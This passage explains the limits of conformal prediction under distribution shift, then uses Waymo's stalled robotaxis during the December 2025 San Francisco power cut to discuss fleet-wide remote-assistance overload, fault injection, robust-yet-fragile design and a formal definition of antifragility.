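With 99 calibration examples and $\alpha=10\%$, $\hat q$ is the 90th smallest score. If the new example comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds for any model, but a poor one produces large sets. A set such as "dog, wolf or fox" can be used as an alarm that triggers a handover.

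The guarantee is an average. A system that covers 91% of ordinary inputs, and none of a rare 1%, still covers 90% overall. It also requires new data to resemble the calibration data. If new inputs come from a distribution $Q$ instead of $P$, the guarantee falls to

$$\Pr\bigl(y\in C(x)\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha-d(P,Q),$$

where $d(P,Q)$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same event. When 1% of inputs are new, the overall guarantee drops only from 90% to 89%, but it promises nothing about that 1%. For a stream made up entirely of new inputs, $d$ is 1 and nothing is left.

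One repair gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new data, but like importance sampling it has nothing to reweight when no such examples exist. Another, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, adjusts $\alpha$ after every prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 if it didn't. This keeps the long-run error rate close to $\alpha$ under any shift at all. But suppose $\alpha=0.1$, $\gamma=0.01$, and a sudden shift makes every set wrong. Each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, so the system makes 12 errors before its sets grow to include every possible answer. A shop forecasting its sales can live with that, and a car can't.

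The calibration step can also set a detector's false-alarm rate, since that depends only on familiar inputs, but calibrating on more familiar inputs doesn't limit how often the detector misses unfamiliar ones.

### When every car asks at once

After an alarm, the system needs a safer action to take. A driverless car can slow down, pull over, or stop and ask a person for help. The people who answer these requests serve the whole fleet, so tests on single cars don't show when there are too few of them.

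On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may also ask a remote worker to confirm that it can go. The company had introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, requests spiked and a backlog formed.

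The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services, asked for details. In its reply, Waymo (2026) put the first dark signals at about noon and reported no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual volume, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to retrieve it. (The SFCTA, the county's transport planning agency, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, and one car could stop several times.)

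The cars did well at most individual junctions. They crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at one of those signals, which Waymo denies, about three in four crossings would have involved no long stop.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and another delayed a public transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of the two hours and 36 minutes of calls on hold. The agency warns that its staff were too busy to record everything, and that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

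A simple calculation shows how a fleet can stall so quickly. Let $N$ be the number of cars, $r$ the number of requests a moving car makes per hour, and $K$ the number of requests the remote workers can answer per hour. Waits are short if $rN$ is below $K$. If it is above $K$, cars join the queue until only about $K/r$ are still moving and the other $N-K/r$ are stopped, waiting for an answer. Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how many remote workers it has for each car, so the figures below are invented. They assume 800 cars and one minute of work per request.

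| Situation | Requests per moving car per hour | Remote workers | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 0.5 | 10 | Very few | Seconds |
| Power cut | 3 | 10 | 600 | 1 hour |
| Power cut, twice the staff | 3 | 20 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| Power cut, fewer requests | 0.6 | 10 | Very few | Seconds |

A single car would always find a remote worker free, so a test with one car could not distinguish the four rows. Doubling the staff helps less than having the cars request help less often, and Waymo mainly worked on reducing requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they need to ask less. It also added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dead signals. The detector's threshold had been cautious enough for one car but produced too many alarms across the fleet.

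Two other things made the recovery harder. The outage that stopped the cars had also cut power to Waymo's own facilities, where the cars return, by about 3 pm. Stalled cars blocked each other, and Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". The overload was partly foreseeable, because dispatchers had made five calls to the same hotline during an earlier emergency on 8 June 2025, totalling 38 minutes, without an effective response.

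No regulator has published a full finding on the causes. The September proposed version of CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026) covers permits, airports and vehicle types but has no section on the power cut. The commissioners adopted the decision on 3 December 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California*. Other authorities have addressed the effects. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces a rule requiring companies to respond to calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds. From July 2028, a state law will fine companies whose cars block emergency workers for more than 30 minutes and require companies to report where their cars are during a system-wide failure, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles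 block first responders*.

### Drawing the recovery curve

A recovery curve plots a service's performance over time, starting from the moment of a shock. The depth and length of the drop, and the area lost under the curve, all depend on how performance is defined.

Suppose the invented fleet of 800 cars faces a three-hour power cut. If the company keeps running, 600 cars are stuck at any moment, for a total of 1,800 lost car-hours. Parking every car at once loses all 2,400 car-hours, so the company provides fewer rides, but it cuts the time cars spend standing in the road from 1,800 car-hours to nearly zero.

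In San Francisco, Waymo stopped offering rides at 5:55 pm and resumed the next day. Reports of obstruction were most frequent between 6 and 8 pm, after rides had stopped, because many cars were still on the streets. A company that measured only its own service would have missed this peak in disruption to other people. By November 2026, Waymo was willing to suspend rides in advance, and ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that it stopped service across the region before a forecast storm.

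### Breaking things on purpose

Engineers can measure a system's recovery curve without waiting for a disaster by causing a failure themselves, a practice called fault injection. Netflix made it well known around 2011 with Chaos Monkey, a program that switched off randomly chosen servers during working hours, when staff were there to respond. Engineers first define normal performance and predict that the system will maintain it despite the fault. They then introduce the fault in a small part of the system, ready to undo it, and compare the result with the prediction.

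An overload test raises demand instead of removing a part. A robotaxi company could send its remote workers simulated requests at a growing rate until waiting times jumped. In the invented fleet, this would happen at 0.75 requests per car per hour, when the 800 cars would need all 600 answers available each hour. The test would find that limit even if nobody at the company had anticipated a power cut.

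Fault injection is the main way a written test can provide evidence about an unlisted shock, because many causes lead to the same few effects. A server can disappear because of a fire, a cut cable or a faulty update, and a system that copes with its disappearance copes with all three. Similarly, either an earthquake or a failed phone network could flood remote workers with requests. Fault injection therefore covers unforeseen causes as long as the engineers injected their effects.

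Testing is less useful for problems that occur together. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs that could fail at once and 161,700 groups of three, too many to test. In San Francisco, the requests surged while depots were without power and emergency workers were busier than usual. Testing each problem separately might not have revealed how severe their combined effect would be.

Exercises with other organisations can reveal some of these combinations. SFMTA wants the state to require robotaxi companies to write emergency plans and rehearse them with city agencies, on paper and where necessary on the road, with stricter requirements for larger fleets. Koopman goes further, arguing in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that a company that mishandles a blackout should have to prove it can handle an earthquake. An exercise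 can't prove that, but it can show how long the hotline takes to answer when 30 people call.

### Robust yet fragile

In 1999 the physicist Jean Carlson and the control engineer John Doyle argued that systems optimized to withstand known disturbances become fragile to unknown ones. One of their examples is a forest whose owner leaves gaps as firebreaks where sparks are most likely. The forest yields more timber than one planted at random, but much of it can burn if a spark lands in an unexpected place or a single gap becomes overgrown.

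A simplified version of their mathematics shows where the fragility comes from. A designer divides one unit of protection among several disturbances. Disturbance $i$ has probability $p_i$, gets a share $r_i$, and does damage $1/r_i$ if it occurs. The expected damage is

$$\sum_i \frac{p_i}{r_i},\qquad \sum_i r_i=1,$$

which is smallest when each share is proportional to $\sqrt{p_i}$. With probabilities of 99% for A and 1% for B, the best plan spends 91% of the protection on A and 9% on B.

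| Plan | Expected damage as designed for | Expected damage if A and B become equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned: 91% on A, 9% on B | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| Even split | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Tuning cuts the expected damage by 40% before the change but triples it afterward. A disturbance that the designer considers impossible gets no protection, and the damage it can cause has no limit.

For some systems the trade is a theorem. For a broad class of linear feedback controllers acting on stable systems, let $S(\omega)$ be the factor by which the controller multiplies a disturbance of frequency $\omega$. Then

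$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(\omega)|\,d\omega=0.$$

A controller that halves disturbances over one band of frequencies must amplify others, for example by doubling them over a band of equal width.

No such law covers machine learning in general, but some experiments fit the pattern. Dong Yin and colleagues found in 2019 that training an image classifier to resist attackers made it better at handling noise, but its accuracy on foggy pictures fell from about 86% to 55%. Similarly, the taxi models that had learned only the shortest routes failed after a detour. However, the argument applies only if the total amount of protection is fixed. Random walks gave the taxi models a better map and more reliable routes without making ordinary directions worse, because they added information instead of moving protection around. Carlson and Doyle's claim is therefore best read as a reason to test every improvement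 on disturbances it was not meant for.

The failure in San Francisco fits the claim only loosely. The confirmation checks made each car safer in small outages but made the fleet more likely to fail in a large one. However, a shortage of remote workers explains the failure just as well.

### Gaining from shocks

Taleb's idea of antifragility promises more than survival, since an antifragile system improves when it is shaken. Jin (2024), in *Preparing for Black Swans*, proposes a definition for systems that learn while making decisions. At each step $t$ the system takes an action $a_t$ and suffers a loss $\ell_t(a_t)$. Its dynamic regret compares this with the losses of a sequence of reference actions $u_t$, which may change as the world changes:

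$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\,\ell_t(a_t)-\ell_t(u_t)\,\bigr].$$

Let $V_T$ measure how much the environment varies over the $T$ steps. The system is antifragile of order $K$ if its regret is $R_T=h(V_T)$ whenever the reference action stays fixed for blocks of $K$ steps. The function $h$ must be non-negative and strictly concave, and it must never exceed $V_T$. Because $h$ is strictly concave, each extra unit of variability adds less regret than the one before. For example, if regret rises from 10 to 20 as variability rises from 100 to 400, the regret per unit of variability halves.

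The total has still doubled. A non-negative function that is strictly concave over all levels of variability can only rise, so a system that meets the definition always has more regret when variability is higher. The definition captures learning that makes each further shock add less regret, which would be valuable, but it is weaker than Taleb's claim that the system gains from shocks.

Even this may be impossible for real surprises. Suppose a coin toss determines the right action at each step. In 1,000 steps, the right action changes about 500 times and any strategy makes about 500 errors. In 2,000 steps, both figures double, so regret grows in proportion to the number of steps. Jin accepts that mathematicians have proved such limits for unpredictable changes, but replies that real environments have structure, such as recurring hidden states or smooth changes, which a system could learn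 and use to anticipate the next change. Jin also concedes that assuming smoothness and predictability may rule out the surprises that the idea is meant for. The paper proposes directions for research and reports no experiment in which a system met the definition.

Jin advises seeking out small, recoverable failures, in simulation where possible, and learning from them. This is close to fault injection followed by repairs, and it works to the extent that the lessons carry over to new situations. Waymo's fleet provides one uncontrolled test of whether they do. After the power cut, the company gave its cars information about blackouts and improved its emergency procedures. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that heavy traffic after a fireworks show on 4 July 2026 stranded dozens of its cars, some of which ran out of power. SFist's *Passenger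 Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes a line of robotaxis waiting behind a disabled one instead of driving around it. Cars had also blocked one another in December, but the repairs Waymo listed afterwards dealt mainly with dark signals and requests for help.
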